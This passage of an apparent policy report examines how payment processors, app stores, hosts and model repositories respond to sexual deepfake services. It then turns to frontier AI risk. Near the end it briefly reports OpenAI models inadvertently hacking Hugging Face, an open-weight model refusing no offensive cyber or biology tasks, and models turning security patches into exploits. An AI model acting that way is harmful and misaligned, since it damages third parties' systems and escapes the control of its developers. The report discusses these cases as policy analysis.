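Civitai's removal of all models of real people in May 2025 is a better test of an intermediary's influence, because payment companies' demands contributed directly to it. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) looked at what people shared elsewhere in the following months. They collected 282,154 posts from a recurring 4chan thread about making sexual deepfakes, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums. They used software to search the 4chan posts for mentions of resources such as models, LoRAs, guides and file-sharing services, and 12 percent of the posts mentioned at least one.

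Mentions of these resources rose briefly in July and August, which the researchers describe as "possible displacement" from Civitai. Their caution is justified because Civitai announced its ban on 22 May and their data begin only on 9 June, the date of the earliest archived thread. Without an earlier baseline, the summer rise could be a reaction to the ban, a return to normal after a quiet June, or something unrelated. June's count also covers only 22 days. Unless the researchers adjusted for this, July would look 41 percent higher even if the daily rate were constant, though the shorter count would not explain why mentions fell again after August.

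In July one user wrote that people had been forced to make new celebrity LoRAs privately since Civitai's ban, and reported finding none for two particular women. The ban had not stopped people from making these models, but it had made some of them harder to get.

People who move to a forum may not get the images they want, either. The researchers counted 17,702 requests to make an image and found replies that fulfilled only 62 of them, or 0.4 percent. Their software missed some replies, so the true rate is probably higher. Even so, a customer who moves from a paid site that delivers in minutes to a forum where strangers ignore most requests will probably obtain fewer images.

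When a service is cut off, some users learn to make the images themselves. Of 71 named users who began posting images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with someone who shared instructions. The researchers don't report how many users had similar interactions but never made images, so this is weak evidence that the instructions led people to start.

On Reddit, mentions of the most heavily promoted nudify app dropped sharply in October 2025. The app had changed its terms to let it end its reward schemes and remove credits from users' accounts, and most later mentions were complaints about missing credits. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that action by a provider can limit the spread of these tools. But the app made this change itself, and nothing in the study connects the change to an intermediary. Mentions also measure advertising rather than use, since people had been posting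 links to earn credits and had less reason to do so once the app could take the credits away. Some moved on to promoting or using other apps.

### The banned models that reappeared

The roughly 5,000 banned Civitai models that users re-uploaded to Hugging Face are the clearest case of displacement, because the files themselves moved. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) counted 33,804 add-on files for reproducing real people on Civitai in January 2025, so the re-uploaded models would be about 15 percent of that total. They may have made up a much larger share of actual use, since people organising an archive would presumably save the popular models first.

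404 Media reported on the re-uploads in July 2025. A week later, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* contrasted them with Hugging Face's public statements against deepfake pornography. It is unclear whether Hugging Face then deleted the 5,000 files.

Later evidence shows that such models often remain available after they are deleted. Cui and colleagues followed links from 4chan's Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026 and found 1,451 downloadable models that their publishers described as sexual. Of these, 98.7 percent were on a single site that archives models removed from elsewhere. Of the models shared through that site, 99.6 percent had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63 percent had been deleted there at least once.

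The researchers counted only links that still worked, so their data leave out models that vanished completely, and the 63 percent figure is not a survival rate for deleted models. If repositories deleted 1,000 models and 900 disappeared for good (again, invented numbers), a search for working links would find only the 100 survivors. Every model it found would have been deleted once, even though only 10 percent of the deleted models survived. Because the sharing is concentrated on one site, that site's host and domain registrar could disrupt much of it, at least until someone set up a copy.

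A perfectly enforced ban on these models would mainly protect celebrities. Among the sexual models built to reproduce a particular person, 98.6 percent depicted famous women, whose many public photographs make training easy. But 55.8 percent of the 24,105 sexual deepfakes that Cui and colleagues identified on the board depicted private individuals. (Their automated test for whether someone was a celebrity was 88 percent accurate on a sample of 100 images.) Newer tools can make a deepfake from one photograph of a classmate without a LoRA of her, so a repository would have nothing to remove.

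New suppliers have also appeared on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on a large freelancing site, including some from sellers who train custom models to generate it. About three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Some may be meeting demand that Civitai used to serve, but the market was growing anyway, and a snapshot leaves out earlier sellers who have since quit. Buyers who now turn to custom models do at least have to pay for them, whereas Civitai's downloads were free.

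### Where payment pressure has worked

Payment companies have a better record against sellers of counterfeit drugs and software, who advertised through spam and took most of their payments by card. In *Priceless*, McCoy and colleagues (2012) used test purchases to track which banks these sellers used over two years, while brand owners and card networks tried to shut down the sellers' accounts. A test purchase showed which bank had accepted the payment, and the brand owner could then complain to the card network. The pressure could work because a few banks served most of the sellers, and finding another willing bank was much harder than replacing a blocked website, which took minutes.

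Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, cite related research that traced all of a spam network's profits to three banks, and credit that discovery with halting the network. They asked whether payments might be a similar weak point for nudify services, and examined 20 of the sites in July 2024. Seventeen accepted cryptocurrency, five of them nothing else. Eight accepted PayPal and seven accepted credit cards.

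Card networks have no direct influence over the five sites that took only cryptocurrency. But four sites offered a discount of 10 to 20 percent to customers who paid in cryptocurrency, which suggests that many customers preferred more familiar payment methods. Sites may recover some of the discount because buyers can't easily reverse cryptocurrency payments.

By 2026 some nudify sites had kept a card checkout by routing payments through cryptocurrency intermediaries, as ISD found when it examined 28 busy sites by hand. The customer enters card details on what looks like an ordinary payment page, and the site receives cryptocurrency. The customer's bank may see only a payment to the intermediary.

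This weakens the method that worked against counterfeit drugs, because a test purchase would identify the intermediary's bank rather than one that knowingly serves a nudify site. But the intermediary still needs an acquirer to accept cards, and a card network could require that acquirer to find out which businesses the intermediary pays. Gibson and colleagues also found that the sites in their sample that took cryptocurrency relied on payment gateways, which handle such payments for merchants. If a handful of intermediaries and gateways serve most nudify sites, those sites depend on a few payment companies, much as counterfeit drug sellers depended on a few banks. Neither study establishes how many intermediaries and gateways there are, which matters more than how many sites display a Visa logo.

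Other substitute payment methods are more scattered. At least four of ISD's 28 sites accepted in-app currency bought through the app stores. One site with an estimated audience of more than a million visitors a month recruited individuals to take payments through their personal accounts, advertising that they could earn $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Payment companies can close such accounts, but they would have to find many small ones, whereas the spam investigators had found three banks.

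These workarounds cost a site money and drive away customers, but a nudify site may be able to absorb the losses because it probably spends very little on each image. In Gibson and colleagues' sample, the average price per image on the cheapest paid plans was 31 cents, and the lowest was six cents. A seller of counterfeit pills has to buy and ship each order, so losing half its customers could bankrupt it, while a nudify site could survive the same loss.

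Lower revenue might still reduce harm by leaving less money for promotion. Eight of the 20 sites ran affiliate programmes, which pay outsiders for bringing in customers, and the six that disclosed their rates paid 25 to 50 percent of the resulting revenue. One site in ISD's study claimed to have paid more than $2.6 million in commissions at rates of up to 40 percent, which implies at least $6.5 million in sales. On Reddit, two thirds of the posts that mentioned a nudify app contained a referral link. A site that loses half its income may have to cut these payments, and fewer newcomers would then hear about it. Nobody has measured this effect, which would show up as slower growth rather than a fall in existing use.

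Payment pressure can do very little to stop people who make sexual deepfakes for free. ISD found a few 4chan users advertising paid accounts, but Cui and colleagues describe the Adult Requests board as a non-commercial community where volunteers gain status by fulfilling strangers' requests. The most prolific volunteer posted 780 sexual deepfakes in 41 days.

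## Who holds the intermediaries to account

Losing payment processing or hosting can ruin a lawful business, even if the cut-off barely reduces the number of sexual deepfakes. A government generally has to cite a law to shut a website and defend the decision in court if the owner objects, but a payment company or host needs only a clause in its contract, which the customer may have accepted without reading.

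Five questions, much like those a court asks about a public agency, help to judge how far such a company answers for a decision:

1. Could the business have read the rule beforehand?
2. Did the company explain what the business had done wrong?
3. Could the business appeal to someone with the power to reverse the decision?
4. Does the company treat similar businesses alike?
5. Can a researcher, journalist or court find out what happened?

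### Three decisions compared

In July 2025 Stripe and PayPal questioned itch.io, a site where anyone can publish and sell independent games, about its adult content. The table compares that episode with Apple's private warning to Grok and with OctoML's decision to stop running Civitai's image generator.

| Test | Stripe and PayPal, July 2025 | Apple, January 2026 | OctoML, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
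| Public rules | Partly: both publish content policies, but the card-network rule behind them is open-ended | Yes, though one guideline covers anything "creepy" | OctoML cited a general commitment to responsible AI and no specific rule |
| Reasons | Itch.io heard some; game makers heard only from itch.io | xAI heard them privately | A general statement to the press |
| Appeal | Unclear: five days after hiding the games, itch.io was still waiting for a final answer | Yes: xAI resubmitted its apps, and Apple has an appeals board | None known |
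| Consistency | Poor: Stripe had served sites that sold sexual AI images | Doubtful | Unknown |
| Outside scrutiny | Only through itch.io's own account | Only through a letter to senators that NBC News obtained | Only through leaked staff messages |

Apple does best, largely because it writes its own rules and deals directly with developers. But it gave xAI several rounds of review while Grok stayed in the store, and that same month it removed 28 lesser-known apps after an audit. Apple could fairly have defended the difference by pointing out that most of what Grok does has nothing to do with undressing people, but it did not do so publicly at the time.

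OctoML offered Civitai no appeal, but this did less damage than it might have because Civitai found a possible replacement within days. An appeal matters much more to a business that has no alternative provider.

Outsiders learned about all three decisions by luck. Civitai's unnamed card processor would be even harder to hold to account, because outsiders don't know which company to ask.

### Steam and itch.io

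The games dispute is the best-documented case of pressure through payment companies affecting lawful work. It began with *No Mercy*, a game that itch.io carried briefly before banning it in April 2025. On 11 July, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout wrote to PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies. The group urged them to stop processing payments for platforms that host games with themes of rape, incest or child sexual abuse, 404 Media reported. Four days later Steam, Valve's large PC game store, banned "certain kinds of adult content". On 23 July itch.io hid every game marked as adult from its search and browsing pages.

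Collective Shout describes itself as a "grassroots movement" against the objectification of women and sexualisation of girls (quoted in GamingOnLinux, *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content*, 2025). Its letter asked payment companies to stop serving whole platforms because of particular games. The organisations that co-signed the letter did not answer when 404 Media asked whether they had tried to verify the accusations.

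Mastercard denied responsibility in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), saying that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions on any game platform, and that it allows "all lawful purchases" on its network.

Valve gave a different account in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*. Valve had asked to talk to Mastercard directly, but Mastercard dealt only with the processors and their acquiring banks. When Valve told the processors that it had tried since 2018 to distribute any legal game, they rejected this and cited Mastercard's rule 5.12.7.

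Both accounts can be literally true, since processors can apply the rule without instructions from Mastercard. Mastercard's claim about lawful purchases is harder to defend, because Rule 5.12.7 prohibits material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value", along with anything else Mastercard considers unacceptable. PC Gamer points out that the removed games were legal in the United States.

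Itch.io's response went much further than Steam's, for reasons the site explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025). Steam approves every product page and could pick out particular games, while itch.io had more than 2 million pages that users had published and labelled themselves. It did not trust those labels enough to rely on them for a targeted search, so it hid all NSFW content and began a review. It also described itself as a small company with limited ability to "push back", and without PayPal it could not have paid many of its creators.

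Itch.io gave game makers no advance notice. It permanently removed some pages and emailed the owners, who could reply with questions. It posted a list of prohibited themes from the card networks, conceding that many of the items were debatable. Buyers kept access to games they already owned unless the creator had taken them down. Itch.io stopped accepting Stripe for adult content and started looking for other processors. By August it was restoring free adult games to its search pages. Payment companies had less reason to object to free games.

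In 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games*, Naomi Clark, who chairs the game design department at New York University, said that Steam had removed hundreds of games, most of which no one was quick to defend. On itch.io, she said, the restrictions affected games about surviving abusive relationships, coping with trauma and coming out as gay. She called the result an "extralegal mess with no accountability or transparency".

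Itch.io was therefore partly responsible for the over-reach. The processors had raised concerns about "some content", and itch.io hid all of it because it could not sort the pages quickly enough and could not risk a mistake. A payment company that threatens a platform's whole income should expect the platform to hide too much. An AI model repository with thousands of unsorted uploads would face the same choice.

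That August, Stripe support workers told several people who rang to complain that the company did not allow LGBTQ content of any kind. Aftermath's *Stripe Says Support Team Reps Were 'Totally Wrong' About LGBTQ Content Ban* reports that Stripe apologised and said it had no such rule. A published policy gives merchants limited protection if support staff describe a different one.

### Stripe's bans and its exceptions

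Stripe's written policy prohibits adult businesses, including sellers of images that show nudity or explicit sex. Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, said that nearly a quarter of the workers and businesses in its survey had reported a Stripe ban. He thought the figure understated the problem because most sex workers avoid Stripe to begin with.

The coalition's summary, *Survey of Financial Discrimination Against Workers in the Adult Entertainment Industry*, gives no separate figure for Stripe. It covers 600 responses from December 2022 to April 2023. In it, 63 percent of respondents had lost an account with a bank or other financial company, and 45 percent of adult businesses had lost an account with a payment app or digital wallet in the previous year. An earlier version, *Financial Discrimination Against Adult Workers Widespread*, had a little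 over 400 respondents. "Nearly a quarter" of respondents would therefore be roughly 100 to 150 people.

A trade association ran the survey, and people who had lost accounts had more reason to answer it. But it included only people still earning money in the industry, so it missed anyone a ban had driven out. The figures are good evidence that closures are common, but they can't provide a reliable rate. Closures can also cost people money they have already earned. In a different survey that Reason (2024) covered, 88.4 percent of 344 sex workers who had lost access to a platform said their income fell, and almost 60 percent of respondents could not get their money back.

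404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* reported in September 2023 that Stripe processed payments for Civitai and the image generator Mage.Space, two AI sites that people used to make sexual images of real women without their consent. Mage.Space let only subscribers, who paid $4 or $15 a month, generate sexual images. At its standard rate of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, Stripe collected about 42 cents or 74 cents from each monthly payment. Mage.Space said its terms prohibited non-consensual images, but the reporters could still find them by searching for a celebrity's name and a sex act. Stripe did not respond to repeated questions.

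Stripe probably treated human performers and AI pornography sites differently because a performer who applies for an account describes a business that Stripe recognises and rejects, while an image generator looks like any other software subscription. Two sites are not enough to show that it preferred AI pornography to human performers. Its inconsistency still cost the performers money, and some of their pictures had gone into the models. Stripe later became stricter with Civitai, but ISD's 2026 scan still detected Stripe on some nudify sites.

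### The case for leaving companies free to refuse

A company can give good reasons for refusing to serve an image generator. Its owners may not want to profit from the product, and businesses can ordinarily choose their customers. It can also act long before a legislature does. OctoML put a filter on Civitai's images in December 2023, almost two and a half years before American platforms had a federal duty to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request.

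Serving the wrong merchant can also be costly. PYMNTS's *FTC Blocks Humboldt From High-Risk Merchants in $12 Million Settlement* (2026) reports that Humboldt Merchant Services, another payment processor, settled with the FTC in September 2026, days after Nuvei settled. A processor that had to keep every customer until a court convicted someone would bear more of these losses and presumably pass them on to honest merchants.

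Harm to a company's reputation is a weaker reason for refusing customers than banks have often claimed. Two federal bank regulators, in adopting a rule on reputation risk, said that their examiners' ratings of that risk had not helped predict which banks would fail once the regulators took ordinary financial ratings into account (Federal Register, 2026). But a bank can lose a lot of money without failing, and the regulators did not study card networks, whose brands appear on checkout pages.

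The freedom to refuse also assumes that the customer can go elsewhere. Visa and Mastercard hold about 85 percent of the American credit card market, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin (2026). Most iPhone users outside Europe and Japan can get apps only from Apple.

Suppose a merchant applies to 20 processors that each reject 80 percent of such applicants (both numbers are invented). If the processors decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 1 percent (0.8^20). If they all apply one network's rule in the same way, the chance is 80 percent. Civitai's nine-month search looks more like the second case, yet PC Gamer names two less cautious processors, Verotel and CCBill, that take major cards.

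The case for a legal duty is strongest for card networks and app stores, whose rules a business can hardly avoid. It is weaker for an individual processor and weaker still for most hosts, since a website can usually find another host.

### When officials push too hard

American courts have set clearer limits on what officials may do to intermediaries than on what intermediaries may do to their customers. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop allowing their cards to be used to buy ads on Backpage, a classified-ads site with an adult section. Both companies did so within days.

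In *Backpage v. Dart*, Judge Richard Posner of the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled that Sheriff Dart had probably violated the First Amendment. An official may criticise a website and try to persuade its suppliers to leave, but may not suppress lawful speech by threatening legal trouble. A Visa executive had stated that the company did not feel threatened, but Posner gave this little weight because an executive was unlikely to admit being afraid of a sheriff. The court ordered Dart to stop making threats but did not require the card networks to take Backpage back.

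The Supreme Court took the same approach in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's other violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional coercion if true. The factors they identified included the official's tone, her power over the company, and whether the company understood her words as a threat. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from personal liability because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

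The attorneys general's 2025 letter to payment companies lies somewhere between persuasion and threat, since its signatories described it so differently. A nudify service would struggle to use these precedents, because much of what it sells is illegal in some states, and officials are allowed to threaten to enforce a law that applies. A site for lawful erotic art would have a better argument, but it would first have to prove that an official caused the processor to cut it off, which is very difficult when the processor refuses to discuss its decision.

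### The campaign against "debanking"

Since August 2025 the US government has also tried to discourage financial companies from refusing customers for political reasons. President Trump's executive order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025) covers banks and any "other financial services provider". It defines politicised debanking as restricting services because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the provider disfavours "for political reasons". Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) notes that the order affects more kinds of institution than a fair-access rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold.

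An AI erotica site could not rely on the order in court, because it creates no right that a private party can enforce. The site would also have trouble meeting the definition, because a processor that dislikes pornography or fears a Mastercard fine does not obviously have a political reason for refusing to serve it.

Several agencies have acted since:

- In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued preliminary findings on the nine largest. The OCC (2025) listed adult entertainment among nine sectors that banks had restricted, alongside coal and firearms.
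- In March 2026 the FTC warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that refusing customers contrary to their own terms of service, or to a customer's reasonable expectations, might be unlawful.
- In April the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation finalised their rule on reputation risk, which took effect on 9 June. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar one in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026).
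- In October the OCC published its full report, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau promised enforcement of its own. Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the bureau could run up against the limits of its authority.

The April rule only stops the two agencies from pressing banks to drop lawful customers over reputation. A bank may still worry about its own reputation, and Mastercard's rule 5.12.7 remains in force. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Debanking Report May Pave Way to Porn Payments* (2026) suggested that the OCC's position might give adult businesses better access to payments. That could happen if banks had been refusing them mainly to please examiners, but the OCC's position would do little about refusals driven by fear of the card networks.

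The FTC's letters reach companies that bank regulators don't supervise. In *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry*, Phillips, Hardy and colleagues (2026) called this a meaningful expansion of the policy. In its letter to PayPal, the FTC (2026) argued that customers can't reasonably avoid the harm when one company dominates and others behave the same way. But a theory that depends heavily on a company's terms gives the company a reason to write broader ones. A performer whom Stripe rejects for selling pornography would have a weak claim because Stripe's terms openly exclude her, while a seller of LGBTQ novels whom Stripe's staff rejected by mistake would have a much better one.

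The October report did produce the kind of evidence that the fifth test requires. The OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes some of the cases, which involved both liberal and conservative customers. JPMorgan Chase employees repeatedly declined services to a conservative retailer and later altered internal records to remove references to its politics. A customer would have had almost no chance of discovering that without a regulator's power to demand documents. But the OCC could not determine how common such refusals were, and it accepted that rules against money laundering can justify turning a customer away.

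Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, wanted banks to judge each customer on objective criteria. "We are not forcing these banks to serve every customer," he said in remarks quoted in *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026).

### The Fair Access to Banking Act

Two bills in Congress, both called the Fair Access to Banking Act, would go further and cover card networks. Representative Andy Barr introduced the House version, H.R.987, and Senator Kevin Cramer introduced the Senate version, S.401. According to PolicyRisk's *Fair Access to Banking Act*, the House bill would require a company to give a written, quantifiable justification for refusing someone. A customer refused unlawfully could sue for three times the damages plus legal fees. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill, large banks that broke the rules could also lose access to Federal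 Reserve lending and to the network that handles direct bank transfers.

If banks faced triple damages, closing a merchant's account would no longer always be the safer choice. At present a bank risks a $200,000 charge from Mastercard for keeping a bad merchant and usually nothing for dropping a good one. With triple damages, a bank would owe $300,000 if a lawful image site proved that the bank had unjustly cost it $100,000.

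Neither bill has become law. LegiScan's *Fair Access to Banking Act* (2025) showed the House version still in committee in July 2026 with 96 sponsors, all Republicans, and PolicyRisk listed the Senate version's status as introduced. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first.

### What Europe requires of app stores and hosts

European law comes closer to meeting the five tests, at least for app stores and hosts. Under the Digital Services Act, a host that removes or hides a user's material, or suspends the account, must give a clear and specific reason, identify the law or contract term it relied on, and say whether it used automation. All but the smallest online platforms must also give users at least six months to file a free internal appeal, and they may not leave the decision to software alone. A user who loses can go to an outside dispute body,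 although its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms send their statements of reasons, without personal data, to a searchable public database.

The Digital Markets Act addresses the lack of alternatives. Apple and Google must allow rival app stores on their phones and apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions to developers in their own stores. An AI image app that Apple rejects for sexual content can therefore try another store in the EU.

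The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons applies to hosts. It does not cover payment companies, because they don't store or carry users' material, and it mostly does not cover content delivery networks. When itch.io hid a European creator's game, itch.io was therefore the company required to explain why, even though it was itself trying to find out what Stripe and PayPal wanted.

### Would a duty to serve protect harmful AI services?

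A strict duty to serve would protect some harmful services, most obviously those whose harm the law does not yet address. The Take It Down Act does not ban nudify tools, so a nudify site could argue that its business was lawful in a state without its own ban, and a payment processor might have to keep serving it until a court disagreed.

Civitai's models of real people are a harder case. Most were probably lawful, and a fair-access law would have made it riskier for payment companies to demand their removal. The same law would have helped the makers of itch.io games about trauma and coming out.

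The Senate bill would still let a company refuse a customer under documented, quantitative standards set in advance. For example, a processor could test an image generator with 100 requests to undress a photo of a consenting adult and refuse the account if more than a stated number succeeded. It could not easily refuse every image generator because it considered the category risky. Testing each service would take more work than closing accounts by category, but it would target the abuse better.

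404 Media's article on game stores suggests another useful distinction. The models on Civitai harmed identifiable people, whereas the incest games on Steam, however unpleasant, did not. A law could let intermediaries quickly refuse products that are likely to injure someone who never agreed to take part, and require stronger evidence when the objection is a matter of taste.

A duty to serve customers might also fail to cover the newer disputes over AI agents. When JPMorgan blocked shopping agents, it let cardholders keep their accounts and refused only the software they wanted to use.

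### Proposals for reform

Barr and Cramer's bills combine a duty to explain with a duty to serve, and Congress could adopt only the duty to explain. Under such a rule, Civitai would have known from a written reason in May 2025 whether its processor objected to pornography, to models of real people or to AI image generation in general. A processor could still have cut off a nudify site the same day, as long as it explained why. Companies might send every merchant the same paragraph about risk, but the House bill requires a quantifiable justification, which is meant to prevent this.

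Senators Durbin and Roger Marshall propose more competition between card networks. Their Credit Card Competition Act, which is meant to reduce the fees that shops pay, would require cards from large banks to work on at least two networks. PYMNTS's *White House Urges Congress to Pass Credit Card Competition Act* (2026) reports that Trump was still pressing for the bill in October. The bill might also help a merchant that Visa or Mastercard had excluded, but only if the second network had looser rules and an acquirer was willing to use it.

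The ACLU and a coalition that includes the sex workers' group Hacking//Hustling asked the FTC to investigate Mastercard's requirements for adult sites, according to the ACLU's *Sex Workers and Legal Advocates File Federal Trade Commission Complaint Against Mastercard*. The FTC's 2026 letters concerned refusals over political and religious views, not requirements for adult sites. An investigation could still help AI services, because the FTC can demand the messages between a network, an acquirer and a processor, which would show who made a decision.

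Hany Farid wants companies to be held accountable for the customers they serve. He told 404 Media in 2023 that people should be asking why cloud and card companies support and profit from these services at all. His demand is compatible with the ACLU's, since Stripe both excluded lawful performers and served sites that exploited their pictures.

Published figures would help with both complaints. The Santa Clara Principles, which civil liberties groups and academics first issued in 2018, call for online platforms to report how much they remove, notify the people affected and offer an appeal. Apple, Google and GitHub have endorsed them. Payment companies could do something similar without naming merchants. Stripe, for example, could publish how many accounts it closed each year in each line of business, how many closures followed a complaint from a card network or a government, and how many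 it reversed. Researchers could then compare closures for adult performers with those for AI image generators without waiting for another leak.

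## What intermediaries can and cannot do about frontier risks

A company that explained every decision and heard every appeal would still do little good if it could not prevent the harm. Against nudify sites an intermediary can often do something, at least for a while. Frontier risk is harder to influence. It is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, such as expert help with biological or cyber attacks, or loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Four questions help to locate the limits of an intermediary's power:

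1. Can it see the activity?
2. Can it judge the danger?
3. Can it act before the harm?
4. Does its withdrawal stop the activity?

The questions break down Kraakman's condition that a gatekeeper prevent misconduct reliably, and a "no" to any of them usually means the condition isn't met. A host that receives a complaint about a blatant nudify site can see the site, judge it and protect future victims, but the operator can move to another host. The table applies the questions to four situations and lists the first question that each intermediary fails.

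| Intermediary | Unreleased model inside a laboratory | Frontier model sold by subscription | Open-weight model already downloaded | Criminal AI service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card network or processor | See: there is no sale | Judge: it sees only the fee | See: there is no sale | See: the service can take cryptocurrency |
| App store | See: there is no app | Judge: dangerous skills need expert testing | See: the model runs outside the store | See: the service needs no app |
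| Cloud provider | Judge: it can measure computing, not discoveries | Judge: for the same reason | See, if the user owns the machines; judge, if the user rents them | Judge, until somebody reports the service |
| Model repository | See: there is no upload | See: there is no upload | Act: the copies are already out | See: it does not know who runs the file |

### Weaknesses found with unreleased models

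Payment rules and app-store guidelines could not have addressed a risk that two leading AI developers disclosed on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI reported that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps passwords and card numbers secret as they travel between computers. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have them.

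Nobody outside the laboratories had bought or downloaded the models, so there was no sale for Visa to refuse or app for Apple to reject. A cloud provider that supplied the machines could have seen that they were busy, but not whether the model was working on a harmless puzzle or on the mathematics behind bank transfers. Withdrawing the machines afterwards would not have erased what the researchers had learned, and cutting off one company beforehand would not have stopped the other from making its own discovery.

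The laboratories took the protective steps themselves. They told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and have brought forward their deadline for replacing the cryptography in their own systems to the first half of 2027. If a laboratory had kept such a finding to itself, its suppliers would probably not have noticed.

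Cloud companies do have one important job here, guarding the models against theft. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a security-conscious provider and a careful customer can together keep out most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A model that can find flaws in internet cryptography is an obvious target for such hackers. Better security would not have prevented the discovery, but it could keep the model away from people who would misuse it.

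An intermediary can also be the victim. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked the model repository Hugging Face, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI later reported that it could have reacted sooner to prevent this. The models were not Hugging Face's customers, so Hugging Face had no account to close. A company in that position can usefully block the connection and raise the alarm, but so could any company with a good security team.

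### Models sold by subscription

Once a laboratory sells its model to the public, payment companies and app stores can hurt it financially, but they learn very little about how customers use the model. A processor that handles a $20 monthly fee cannot tell whether the subscriber wants help with a chemistry essay or a chemical weapon. Closing the laboratory's whole account would cut off a vast number of harmless customers to stop a few dangerous ones, who might already have their answers.

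An app reviewer could type in a few alarming questions, but it would take a specialist to recognise a correct step towards a biological weapon in the answers. Recognising a fake nude requires no such expertise.

The developer is much better placed than an intermediary to limit frontier risks, because it receives every request and can treat users differently. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Neither a card network nor an app store could have distinguished between users so finely.

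A processor could require an AI laboratory to undergo outside safety tests as a condition of service, much as Mastercard requires consent records from adult sites. It would have to rely on others to design the tests and interpret the results. The laboratory would also be a far stronger customer than Civitai, and the processor's other customers might well depend on the laboratory's products, just as Cloudflare's customers needed Google.

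### How long a restriction lasts

A closed laboratory's restrictions only work until somebody publishes an open-weight model with the same abilities. At the start of December 2026, open-weight models were about three months behind closed ones in general capability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of AI progress. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

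The gap between open and closed models is longer in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reported a lag of four to seven months for two other open models in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups tested different models in different ways, so their figures do not show that the gap widened over the summer.

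Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses could therefore be much longer than three months.

Open-weight models can already do damage. When the makers of the Firefox browser fix a security flaw, the corrected code can become public before the update reaches users. An attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack anyone who doesn't have the update yet. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. An earlier version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or sensitive biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight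 AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Reserving strong hacking abilities for well-meaning users gives defenders time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Six months is long enough to repair many flaws, and a hospital that installs its updates in that time is better off than one that had no warning. Uren (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that it is now pointless to argue about such restrictions. But the delay will end, and an intermediary that helps enforce a closed laboratory's restrictions cannot extend it.

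### What happens after a download

Someone with an image model on a home computer needs no further help from any intermediary, but the largest language models are too large for a home computer. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Stored compactly, at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes. Just loading them would require 18 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each.

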